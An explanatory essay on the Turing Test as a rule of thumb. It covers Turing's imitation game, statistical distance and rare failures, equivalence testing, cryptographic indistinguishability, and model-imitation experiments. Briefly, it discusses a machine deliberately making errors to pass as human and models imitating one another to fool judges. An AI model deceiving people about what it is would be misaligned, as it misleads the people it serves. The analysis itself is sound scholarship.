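# The Turing Test as a rule of thumb: when "we can't tell the difference" hides differences that matter

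## Turing's question and the rule drawn from it

The Turing Test assesses whether a machine can hold a written conversation so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, under the name "imitation game", to replace the question of whether machines can think. It is a behavioural test, meaning that the judge sees only what the machine does or says, not how it works inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that at the end of the twentieth century, fairly simple questions could still expose the programs entered for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing Test competition. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular individuals, points out that large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce more of it, have performed strongly in several versions of the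 test since 2023.

The same standard also works as a rule of thumb, the indistinguishability rule: if a judge cannot tell X from Y, people may treat X as Y. The rule is often sensible, and people use it every day, for example when they pick either of two matching screws for a hinge. In AI, though, people use it for much larger decisions. Turing never stated the rule in this general form, and what he wrote is more guarded than much of what others have built on it.

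### The game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) first describes a game without a machine. It has three players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) of either sex. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which one is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can say the same. The players communicate in writing, ideally by teleprinter, so that their voices don't reveal the answer.

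Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He offered this question in place of "Can machines think?". The machine therefore has to match the error rate set by the man–woman game. If interrogators went wrong in, say, 40 per cent of those games, they would have to go wrong just as often with the machine. The philosopher Jack Copeland (2004), who introduced the paper in the collection *The Essential Turing*, makes this point against Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, who had called the man–woman version a red herring.

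Turing varied the details of his test. Later in his paper, a man plays part B. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) counts four variants of the new question, with the machine imitating a woman, a man, a human being or a different machine. Most later experimenters have used a machine, a person and a judge who must say which is which.

The judge may ask about anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the respondent declines, saying it never could write poetry), sets a small chess problem, and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds the respondent answers 105,621, which is off by 100. A machine trying to pass as human has good reason to be slow and make occasional mistakes, and Turing said later in the paper that it would make them deliberately. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the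 Turing Test*, takes this as the key to the whole design, arguing that the target is ordinary human performance, errors included, and that a machine that is always right would fail.

Turing also made a forecast, which people have often confused with the pass mark. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. A judge who was right 70 per cent of the time would still be doing clearly better than chance, which is 50 per cent. In 2014 some people announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the test because it had fooled 33 per cent of its judges, but that is a pass only if one treats Turing's forecast as a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the percentage, the time limit and the number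 of exchanges can all be adjusted. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, sets a much stricter standard, requiring that the judge do no better than a coin flip after an hour of conversation. In general, a machine passes if the judge does no better than chance at identifying it, or no better than some margin above chance that the experimenters have stated.

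### Why Turing changed the question

Turing distrusted the usual way of answering "Can machines think?", which would start by defining "machine" and "think". He argued that if the definitions followed common usage, an opinion poll would settle the matter, which was absurd. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". The game replaces it with a question that people could test by counting how often a number of interrogators get it right.

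The game also reflects Turing's view of which differences between people and machines matter. Typed text hides faces, voices and hands, and Turing regarded this as an advantage because it separated intellectual capacities from physical ones. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He made the same point on the radio two years later, saying that nobody who asks about thinking is interested in the fact that a brain has the consistency of cold porridge. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts the broadcast in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. So Turing did argue for ignoring what his judge could not see, but his argument was about thinking. Someone who wanted to know whether a machine could nurse a patient would have to consider some of the physical differences too.

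Turing also did not claim that the two questions meant the same thing. He conceded in 1950 that opinions would differ about the substitution and that nobody could abandon the original question altogether. In January 1952 the BBC broadcast *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing declined to define thinking. In a passage that McDermott quotes, he said that asking whether machines can pass the test is not the same as asking whether they think, but that it "seems near enough for our present purposes" and raises much the same difficulties. He was speaking in a discussion among four academics who needed something definite to argue about, and a substitute that is close enough for that purpose may not be adequate for deciding what to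 do with a machine.

Turing was also more cautious in 1952, when he thought it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", as Newman put it. His 1950 forecast was about a short game with an average questioner.

### How much a pass would show

Readers have taken Turing's claim at three different strengths.

On the strongest reading, passing the test is logically sufficient for intelligence, meaning that nothing in any conceivable world could pass without being intelligent. A single conceivable exception would refute this claim, and in 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described one, a machine that only looks up stored replies. Copeland answers that such a machine could not work in the actual world, and that Turing needed his principle to hold only in the actual world.

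A more modest claim is that passing the test justifies calling a machine intelligent unless we later learn something that undermines that judgment. The philosopher James Moor gives the example of discovering that a person was secretly running the machine by remote control.

The weakest claim is that a pass raises the probability of intelligence. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows by how much:

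odds after the pass = odds before × (chance that an intelligent machine passes ÷ chance that an unintelligent one passes)

Suppose someone gives a machine a 10 per cent chance of being intelligent, and thinks that an intelligent machine would pass 80 per cent of the time and an unintelligent one 20 per cent of the time. A pass is then four times as likely if the machine is intelligent, so it raises the odds of intelligence from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 per cent. Longer questioning, more skilled interrogators and more sessions should all make it harder for an unintelligent machine to pass, so a pass under those conditions is stronger evidence of intelligence. Turing gave no such figures, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his test greatly underspecified for that reason.

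Which of these did he mean? The logical reading has little going for it. Turing refused to offer a definition, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating such models as persons, likewise finds that he did not make indistinguishability a logically sufficient condition for thought. His text fits the probabilistic reading best, though the usual argument for it is a little quick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relies mainly on the forecast, with its percentages; but an examination can have a percentage score and still end in a plain pass or fail. Turing's comparison of the game with a viva voce is better evidence. Teachers use this kind of oral examination to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Good answers under questioning count in the student's favour, they count for more the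 longer they hold up, and an examiner can still have second thoughts. (His remark that people credit one another with thought by "polite convention" is about other minds in general and does not fix the strength of the test.)

But Turing did use the word "criterion", which suits the middle reading just as well. It may also be a mistake to rely heavily on his exact wording. His friend Robin Gandy, whom Copeland quotes, remembered the essay as propaganda more than philosophy, and remembered Turing giggling as he read parts of it aloud.

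### The rule as an argument

Whatever Turing intended, the practical rule needs no theory of thinking. It has two premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1: This judge cannot tell X from Y in this test.
- Premise 2: What this judge cannot tell in this test does not matter for this use.
- Conclusion: Treat X as Y for this use.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. An experimenter can establish premise 1 by running enough trials. But the premise is about a particular judge and a particular test, so it doesn't establish a property of X itself. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which tests a language model in Finnish with Finnish judges, likewise warns that the outcomes of Turing Tests are not properties of models alone.

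The argument depends mainly on premise 2. A judge who asks no questions and reads no answers cannot tell a chess champion from a kettle, so premise 1 is true even though the two are different. Real judges fall somewhere between this one and a perfect one. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), which analyses the test in terms of the information that reaches the judge, observes that a failure to distinguish can come from the observer's limitations even when the two things differ underneath. The score would be the same if the two things were alike.

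How something will be used matters as much as who judges it. Suppose a taster cannot tell decaffeinated coffee from ordinary coffee. The two may well be interchangeable for someone choosing what to serve after dinner, but not for a lorry driver with six hours of motorway ahead. Premise 1 is the same in both cases, and the tasting was equally well run, but the cases differ in whether anything the taster missed affects what the coffee is for. More tasting would not reveal that, because it requires knowing something about caffeine.

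In general, a test cannot show that what it leaves out is unimportant. Support for premise 2 has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how X works or a record of what happened when people used X for the same purpose before. Turing's remarks about beauty competitions and cold porridge provided this kind of support in his own case.

Turing wanted the interrogator to be average, and in the 1952 version the interrogator "should not be expert about machines". Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, explains this by Turing's quarrel with critics who were sure of human superiority, and describes it as a light-hearted challenge to let an ordinary person try to spot the machine. Kabbach thinks "average" refers mainly to the pooled verdict of many interrogators. On either account the choice suited Turing's purpose, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on a program's diagnoses has no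 reason to copy it.

### What the pragmatists required

The rule can look like common sense with support from the American pragmatists. Charles Peirce and William James held that a difference which makes no practical difference is no difference at all. Peirce (1878) argued in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* that our whole idea of a thing is our idea of the effects we take it to have that could conceivably matter in practice. Even the finest distinction of meaning, he wrote, consists in "a possible difference of practice". His example was the dispute over whether consecrated wine is really blood. If both sides expect exactly the same effects on the senses from the cup, now and in the future, he thought they only imagined that they disagreed.

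James (1907) put it more memorably in *What Pragmatism Means*: "There can be no difference anywhere that doesn't make a difference elsewhere". The difference has to show itself to "somebody, somehow, somewhere and somewhen".

The pragmatists' demand is much weaker than the one in premise 2. They let a difference count if it would affect anyone's conduct, at any time, in any circumstances that might arise. Peirce explicitly included improbable circumstances, and James included remote effects. Under premise 2, a difference counts only if one judge notices it during one test. Caffeine that no taster detects would not count under premise 2, but it would for the pragmatists, because it can keep the drinker awake at night. Someone can therefore accept everything Peirce and James said and still reject premise 2 in most cases.

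Peirce once came closer to the rule. He imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and burns up before anything has touched it, and he held that calling it soft would not be false. By 1905 he regarded this as a serious mistake. He now held that the diamond was hard, because it would have resisted scratching if anyone had tried. Even his earlier view concerns a stone that nobody ever tests, which is a very different case from a stone that one person has examined for five minutes.

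The two positions come closer when the use is narrow enough. If the judge sees everything that could matter for that use, then any difference the judge misses has no practical effect on it. James reports that the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald used to ask his students how the world would differ if one alternative or the other were true. Asking this about X and Y, with a particular use in mind, is about the best check on premise 2.

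### Four uses in AI

People apply the rule to AI for at least four purposes, and premise 2 amounts to something different in each.

The oldest use of the rule is to credit a machine with thought. *Cultural Competence in Context* opens with the common view that a computer has demonstrated human-like intelligence if a person cannot distinguish it from a human. This conclusion assumes that whatever typed conversation conceals has no bearing on whether something thinks. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, regrets that Turing's playful paper has become a "sober benchmark" of progress.

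Another purpose is to replace a person with a machine, and Turing's own paper contains an early case. When Turing wrote it, a "computer" could still be a person who did calculations by fixed rules, and he described digital computers as machines meant to carry out any operation that such a person could. The replacement worked because an employer who wanted the figures lost nothing by getting the same ones from a machine. Now suppose a company lets a language model answer customers' letters because customers cannot tell its replies from the staff's. Premise 2 is then the assumption that the staff did nothing useful apart from writing replies. That assumption is false if one of them used to notice when twenty people complained about the same faulty hinge.

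Researchers also accept simulated people as data. They set up a model to answer as a particular person would, and *Who are you?* reports that most work so far has checked such models by measuring how closely their survey answers, or their choices in economic games, match the real person's. When the match is close, researchers may be tempted to question the models instead of the people. If they do, premise 2 has to cover questions that nobody has yet asked the people, since there is little reason to repeat a survey whose answers are already known.

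Finally, developers and their customers trust a system because it behaved well in tests. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) compares today's measures of error, accuracy and hallucination (a model's production of false or unverifiable statements) with Turing's test, because both assess behaviour and leave open what goes on inside. Here the judge is usually a scoring program, and Y is a system that deserves the trust, one that would go on behaving well after the tests, rather than a human being. A developer who releases a model because its error rate is low is treating it as Y, and premise 2 is the belief that the tests covered everything that users will ask of it and that matters to them.

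## What it means to be unable to tell two things apart

Premise 1 of the indistinguishability rule, that a judge cannot tell X from Y, is incomplete until we specify who the judge is, what the judge may ask, how much time and which tools the judge has, and how far above chance the judge may score before X and Y count as different. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes this point in *Types and Degrees of Turing Indistinguishability; Thinking and Consciousness* (2025) and concludes that there is no single Turing Test.

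Schwitzgebel illustrates it with two tests. In his low-bar test, ordinary users talk to a machine for perhaps five minutes, and it passes if 20 per cent of them guess wrong. A machine could therefore pass even if 80 per cent of its judges recognised it. In his high-bar test, experts at telling people from machines have an hour or more to judge, and the machine fails if even 55 per cent of them guess correctly. In June 2025, he thought that the best language models already passed the low-bar test and that none would pass the high-bar test for a long time.

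Whether judges can tell a machine from a person also depends on the topic and the judges' tools. A machine may pass for a person when discussing sport and fashion but not consciousness, and it may fool unaided judges but not those with AI-detection software. One of Schwitzgebel's readers asked whether it also matters that judges know they are judging. Even an expert might not wonder whether the voice at a drive-through window belongs to a machine.

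How strict the test should be depends on its purpose. For a customer service bot, it may be enough that ordinary people can't tell it from a human during short exchanges on a few topics. Someone who wants an artificial girlfriend may expect hours of conversation, but may forgive or even welcome the occasional lapse. Schwitzgebel doubts that any machine will ever reliably fool specialists who have unlimited time and tools and need only do slightly better than 50 per cent. If he is right, no machine will be "indistinguishable" from a human unless the definition allows some margin.

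### How far apart two sources are

Suppose a referee tosses a fair coin and shows the judge one output, from X if the coin lands heads and from Y if it lands tails. The output can be a word, a letter or a whole conversation, and the judge must say which of the two produced it. The judge's distinguishing advantage is the probability of a right answer minus one half, so a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.1. (Cryptographers often use twice this figure, which is the difference between how often the judge answers "X" to outputs of X and how often to outputs of Y.) A judge who is wrong 90 per cent of the time has a negative advantage, −0.4, but can still distinguish X from Y, because anyone who reversed the verdicts would be right 90 per cent of the time.

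The total variation distance, or TV, describes the two sources without reference to any particular judge. Take any set S of possible outputs, and compare the probability P(S) that X produces something in the set with the probability Q(S) that Y does. TV is the largest difference that any set gives:

TV = largest value of P(S) − Q(S) = ½ × the sum, over all outputs, of the difference between their two probabilities

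The total variation distance (TV) between two sources is 0 if they produce every output equally often, and 1 if they have no outputs in common. Suppose a receptionist opens her calls with "Hello" 50 per cent of the time, "Hi" 30 per cent and "Good morning" 20 per cent, and a program that stands in for her uses the same greetings 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the time. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, and TV is half their sum, which is 10 points, or 0.1.

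TV determines how well any judge can do. A judge's strategy amounts to choosing a set S of outputs that will get the answer "X". The judge is then right about X with probability P(S) and right about Y with probability 1 − Q(S). Each source comes up half the time, so

probability of a right answer = ½P(S) + ½(1 − Q(S)) = ½ + ½(P(S) − Q(S))

The best judge picks the S that maximises P(S) − Q(S), and the maximum is TV. Given one output, this judge is therefore right with probability ½ + TV/2, which is called the judge bound. In the greetings example, the best judge answers "program" on hearing "Good morning" and "receptionist" otherwise, and is right 55 per cent of the time. Statisticians call the result Le Cam's lemma, and *Lecture Notes 27*, from a statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University, proves it in terms of the judge's errors.

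If the total variation distance between the two sources' output distributions is 0, the outputs hold no information about their source and no judge can do better than chance, which is an encoding failure. If the distance is above 0 and a judge still does no better than chance, the judge has missed information in the outputs, which is a readout failure.

TV also limits how different the consequences can be. Suppose each output leads to a result that can be measured as a number, such as a cost in pounds. The average results under X and Y then differ by at most TV multiplied by the range of the measure, which is its highest possible value minus its lowest. This outcome bound holds because X's distribution can be turned into Y's by moving a share of probability equal to TV, and moving that share changes the average by at most the same share of the range. The program moves 10 per cent of the greetings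 from "Hello" to "Good morning", so if callers rate greetings from 0 to 10, the average ratings can differ by at most 1 point.

### When the bounds justify the rule

Together, the two bounds make the best case for the indistinguishability rule. If the best possible judge barely beats chance, TV is small, and average outcomes can differ by only a small fraction of their range. Anything worked out from the output alone, such as a grade, a summary or a decision, can also differ between X and Y by no more than the outputs did. Clément Canonne calls this TV's "immunity to post-processing" in *Lecture 11*, lecture notes on learning and testing probability distributions.

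But the argument works only if the judge was the best possible one. An ordinary judge's score gives only a minimum distance between the sources. An advantage of 0.05 implies that TV is at least 0.1, but it could be 0.9 if the judge missed most of the clues. The best judge also knows exactly how often each source produces each output, as the guesser does in Canonne's version of the game. Nobody knows this about conversations, and finding out is infeasible. Canonne shows that the number of samples needed to learn a distribution grows in proportion to the number of possible outputs. He counts about 13.8 billion possible outputs for a lottery ticket with six numbers from 1 to 49, and conversations can take vastly more forms.

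The test inputs also have to match what people ask in practice, because the distance between two systems depends on the inputs. Two systems that agree on small talk may disagree about drug doses, so we can't use a small TV distance measured on small talk to predict how they will compare when someone asks about a dose.

The test also works only if everything that matters is in the output. A judge could find no difference between a model's letters and those of the employee who noticed the faulty hinge, and never learn that she had noticed it.

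### One disastrous answer in 10,000

Even when all of this holds, a small TV doesn't rule out a large loss. Suppose a substitute behaves exactly like a person, except that in one conversation in 10,000, at random, it gives a disastrous answer that no person would give. *Lecture Notes 27* point out that replacing a given share of a source's outputs with arbitrary others moves its distribution by at most that share. Here the TV is exactly that share, 0.0001, because the person never gives the disastrous answers.

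The best judge says "substitute" after a disastrous answer and "person" otherwise. By the judge bound, this judge is right 50.005 per cent of the time. If the experimenters recorded only whether the judge was right, they would need about 270 million verdicts to have even a 50 per cent chance of finding that the judge did significantly better than guessing.

Now suppose each disastrous answer costs £1 million and every other answer costs nothing. The outcome bound limits the average difference to 0.0001 × £1 million, or £100 per conversation, which is exactly the difference in this example. Over 10 million conversations, the substitute gives about 1,000 disastrous answers, costing about £1 billion in total. The bound is correct, but when the range of costs is this large, even a tiny distance allows large losses.

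A judge who sees many conversations from the same source does much better:

| Conversations judged together | Chance that the substitute's include a disastrous answer | Best judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 50.005% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 54.8% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 81.6% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 97.5% |

The middle column is calculated as 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, where n is the number of conversations. Every row compares the same two sources, so whether they count as distinguishable depends on how much of their output the judge sees.

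Rare disasters are easier to detect by searching transcripts for them than by counting a judge's right answers. Canonne compares two problems with coins. Telling a coin that never lands heads from one that does so with a small probability e takes about 1/e tosses, whereas telling a fair coin from one with a bias of e takes about 1/e². Searching transcripts is like the first problem and counting right answers is like the second, so 30,000 transcripts will probably expose a failure that would take hundreds of millions of verdicts to show up in the judge's score. The search works only if the experimenters can recognize the failure.

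### When a test finds nothing

Even if experimenters find no disasters in n conversations, the true rate of disasters could be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. They take it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They also warn surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe because nobody has yet seen a complication.

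After 1,000 conversations without a disaster, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000. That is 30 times the imaginary substitute's failure rate, and would allow 30,000 disasters in 10 million conversations. Even this limit holds only if the test conversations were a fair sample of those in use.

The rule of three ignores what experimenters already knew, and some statisticians object to that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that experimenters should combine the result with their earlier information, and that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Suppose an earlier version of the substitute failed once in 10,000 conversations, and the new version is probably similar. After 1,000 clean conversations, a reasonable estimate of the failure rate is about 1 in 11,000, well below the rule's upper limit. But the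 estimate was already 1 in 10,000 before the test. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from the older version, so its reliability depends on how similar the two versions are.

Judges' scores can also hide a real difference when a study is small. If 12 of 20 judges identify the machine, their score of 60 per cent is not significantly different from guessing. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 per cent, so the result is also compatible with judges who are right four times out of five. In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume there is no difference and reject that assumption only on strong evidence. Small or careless studies rarely produce such evidence, so they are easier for a machine to pass.

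Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, researchers set an equivalence margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and they must then show that the true difference is smaller. With a margin of 5 percentage points, they must show that the judges are right less than 55 per cent of the time. Twenty judges are too few to show this even if exactly ten are right, because the upper confidence limit is then around 70 per cent. If the judges are guessing, about 600 verdicts give an 80 per cent chance of showing it.

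*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) applies this approach to deciding whether a language model may replace people who label data for research. The test requires at least three people and between 50 and 100 examples. It leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each example, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. The model counts as beating the person if a statistical test rules out that the person's success rate is higher than the model's by the margin or more. A model that beats at least half of the people may replace them. On nine of the ten datasets in the study, at least one of six models passed.

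The margin needs a good reason. Calderon and colleagues justify theirs by the lower cost of using a model, which makes sense for routine labels but less so where a wrong label could hurt someone. Their sample sizes are also better suited to comparing typical performance than to finding rare mistakes. If a model made no serious errors in 100 examples, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 per cent, by the rule of three.

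A margin on the judge's score can be far too wide. By the judge bound, a score of 55 per cent for the best possible judge corresponds to a TV of 0.1. If a substitute gave a disastrous answer in 9 per cent of its conversations and otherwise behaved exactly like a person, that judge would score only 54.5 per cent, and the substitute would pass Schwitzgebel's high-bar test. Anyone worried about disasters should set the margin on the rate of disastrous answers instead of the judge's score.

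### Judges with limited computing power

The indistinguishability rule is sound in cryptography because cryptographers say exactly which judges they mean. For example, a program can stretch a secret 128-bit key into a million bits that look random. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so the program can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different strings, a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length. The TV between its output and true randomness is therefore almost 1. A judge with unlimited time could try every key and see whether any produces the string, but at a billion billion keys per second, this would take about ten trillion years.

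Cryptographers call two sources computationally indistinguishable if no judge with a feasible running time has more than a negligible advantage. In the standard definition, which LibreTexts' *Indistinguishability* uses, "feasible" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security setting, such as the length of the key. "Negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. Reyzin (2019), in *Lecture notes on Indistinguishability*, prefers to state the running time and the advantage as numbers, because somebody has to choose a key length. A designer might want every attacker who runs for up to 2¹¹² steps to have an advantage of at most 2⁻⁶⁰. Over ten million uses, that advantage adds up to less than one in a hundred billion. The substitute with one disaster in 10,000 falls far short of this standard.

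If the program meets the definition, people can use its output in place of truly random bits for any feasible use that depends only on the bits, because every such use is itself one of the judges the definition covers. Suppose a weather simulation gave noticeably different results with the two. Running the simulation and looking at the result would tell them apart. Since the simulation runs in a feasible time, it is one of those judges, so no such simulation exists if the program meets the definition. Premise 2 of the rule, that what the judge cannot tell does not matter for this use, therefore needs no separate support here.

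The guarantee usually assumes that some mathematical problem is hard, and it doesn't hold against someone who has seen the key. Even so, the Turing Test has no comparable guarantee. An interrogator who chats for five minutes is one judge with one way of asking questions, and most of the uses people have in mind for the machine are nothing like that chat.

At least one theorem of this kind applies to language models. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) studied recurrent neural networks, which read text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time while keeping a working memory. They proved that training such a network only to predict the next token can make the text it generates indistinguishable from its training text, to within a chosen margin. The result holds for every judge that is itself a recurrent network, up to a chosen size and running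 time, and that looks at a window of k tokens together with the text before it.

The proof relies on the fact that a judge that can tell the model's text from the training text can be used to improve the model. Lowering the probability of the continuations that the judge flags would improve the model's predictions. The procedure is therefore to train one model, then a slightly larger one, and to keep the first if the larger one predicts hardly any better. If a judge in the class could still tell the kept model's text from the training text, the larger model would have been large enough to use that judge's verdicts and would have predicted noticeably better.

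The theorem assumes that training finds the best network of each size, which real training does not guarantee. The model size it requires grows with the fourth power of one over the margin, so going from a margin of 0.1 to one of 0.0001 multiplies the size by a trillion. The bound on running time grows faster than exponentially with the length of the window. Cao and Vempala also give an example of text that models with realistic computing power cannot match. A training text might contain the sentence "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ..." with the right answer, because its author started with the primes and multiplied them. A model that has to complete the sentence must find the factors, and it will fail if the numbers are large enough. A judge can check the answer by multiplying, so it can detect the failure even if it is much less capable than the model.

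### The Generalized Turing Test

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) applies the cryptographers' definition to conversation. In its Generalized Turing Test, a copy of system B acts as the judge and talks to an unknown partner. Half the time the partner is another copy of B, and half the time it is a different system, A, instructed to imitate B. A passes if B's distinguishing advantage is no greater than a stated margin. B is both the judge and the model for imitation, as human beings are in Turing's game.

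The paper also defines a much stronger relation, in which A's outputs stay close to B's in total variation distance after any preceding conversation, so no judge could do much better than chance. But the paper notes that "there is no good way to test it", because A would have to match B on infinitely many conversations. Letting B choose the questions makes the test practical, but the result then holds for B as the judge and may not hold for anyone else.

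Mitropolsky and colleagues ran 2,160 of these games among nine language models in use in April 2026, along with smaller experiments that varied the conditions. Strong judges did much better with more turns. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude judged correctly 40 per cent of the time after one turn and 90 per cent with three or more. Extra turns did not help Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, which Gemini still fooled nearly every time.

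In another experiment, a third model acted as judge. Claude could still separate some of the models with a margin as large as 0.3, but DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 32B could not rank them at any margin above zero. The permitted questions also mattered for at least some judges. Most games included questions about the partner's identity or style. When the experimenters banned these questions, most of the results they rechecked held up, but those with Claude as judge changed the most.

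Preparation can also turn a failure into a pass. Gemini's imitation of Claude went from clearly distinguishable to essentially indistinguishable once Gemini could question a copy of Claude beforehand. Preparation doesn't always help, though, and some models picked up a few of the copy's habits and exaggerated them into a caricature. The paper imagines an extreme case in which a system B asks its partner for a password that every copy of B knows. A system that matched B in every other way would fail without the password, but it would pass perfectly if it could ask a copy of B for it first. Failing the test therefore shows that there is a difference, but the difference may be unimportant.

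### Small differences along a chain

People often apply the rule more than once. A company replaces the first version of a system with a second because nobody notices a difference, and later replaces the second with a third for the same reason. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between the first version and the last is at most the sum of the distances between successive versions, and it can equal that sum. Suppose a company makes twenty replacements, each at a distance of 0.01 from the version before. The best judge of any single replacement is right 50.5 per cent of the time, but the best judge of the first version against the last may be right 60 per cent of the time.

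*Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) notes that versions of the triangle inequality also hold when the judges have limited computing power. Cryptographers often use this to show that two systems are indistinguishable. They construct a series of intermediate systems and show that each is indistinguishable from the next, a method LibreTexts calls a hybrid proof. The method works because the advantage at each step is so small. A thousand steps with an advantage of 2⁻⁶⁰ each add up to less than 2⁻⁵⁰.

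In the Generalized Turing Test, the judge changes from one comparison to the next, so A may fool B and B may fool C without A fooling C. Mitropolsky and colleagues found that, with a margin of zero, A also fooled C in just under 60 per cent of such cases, and that the share rose as they widened the margin. Some of the failures may be noise, since each score comes from 50 to 80 games and could easily be off by more than 10 percentage points.

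Drug regulators call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity (the share of ill patients that the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears), with a margin of 5 percentage points on each. Their simulated developer kept proposing updates that made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which measure got worse. Every update was within the margin, but each pair lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so eight updates used up the whole margin on both. A policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version let the decline continue, and the final software was significantly worse than the original on both measures.

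Software can still get worse when every update is compared with the original version. In another simulation the software first improved and then alternately got worse and better. This policy gave some of the worst results, because it accepted any decline that left the software close to its original performance. Bio-creep stayed under control when each update had to compare acceptably with every version approved before it. Feng and colleagues found that such strict policies could be slower to accept large improvements.

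### Goodman on forgery

A judge's abilities can also change over time. In *Languages of Art* (1968), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman imagined someone looking at a painting and a forgery of it without being able to tell which is which. He asked whether there is any aesthetic difference between the pictures for a viewer at a given time if the viewer cannot tell them apart at that time by "merely looking". Allesøe explains in *Goodman and Cavell on fakes* that merely looking excludes instruments people don't ordinarily use for looking at things, and that what it reveals depends on practice and training as well as good eyesight.

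One view, which applies the indistinguishability rule to art, is that there can be no aesthetic difference between an original and a forgery that looks the same. Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* attributes this view to Alfred Lessing and Arthur Koestler. When a museum learns that a picture is a forgery, nothing that visitors can see in it has changed, and Koestler concluded that the picture's origin is extraneous information.

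Goodman disagreed, arguing that knowing which picture is the forgery matters even while the viewer can't tell the two apart. The philosopher Robert Hopkins quotes the passage in *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination*. The knowledge is evidence that there may be a difference the viewer can learn to see. It turns looking at the pictures into training for seeing that difference, and it affects what the viewer looks for in each.

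His best evidence is the case of Han van Meegeren, who painted new pictures and passed them off as undiscovered works by Vermeer. Leading experts accepted them, although today even amateurs can see how different they look. Hopkins's explanation is that while the forgeries counted as Vermeers, they were part of the standard by which experts judged other Vermeers. Once people knew the truth, they could compare the van Meegerens as a group with the Vermeers, and the differences became easy to see. The paint hadn't changed, so the experts' mistake had been a readout failure, but people couldn't correct it by looking alone. They first had to learn from some other source which pictures were forgeries.

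Goodman also considered a harder case, in which nobody will ever be able to tell the two pictures apart. Hopkins thinks Goodman's argument runs into trouble here, because it relies on differences that the viewer may one day learn to see, and this pair has none. The objection seems right, so the argument does not show that every pair has such a difference. But Goodman had a reply to anyone who claims that nobody will ever tell a particular pair apart. That claim has to rest on something other than looking, because there may be a difference that nobody has noticed yet.

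## What it shows when a language model passes for a person

In older three-party tests, where a judge questions a person and a language model side by side, judges identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report the first models to do better, in experiments they first made public in early 2025. The side-by-side design is harder for a machine to pass than a one-on-one chat because the judge can compare the machine directly with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is human. A judge who meets partners one at a time can go wrong by calling everyone human.

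### The games

The players were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness, whom the interrogator questions. The interrogator had both chats open on a split screen and sent the first message in each. Messages could have at most 300 characters, and the machine's replies arrived after a short delay, as if someone were typing. After at most five minutes, the interrogator said which witness was human, how sure they were, and why. There were 1,023 games, and a typical conversation had eight messages.

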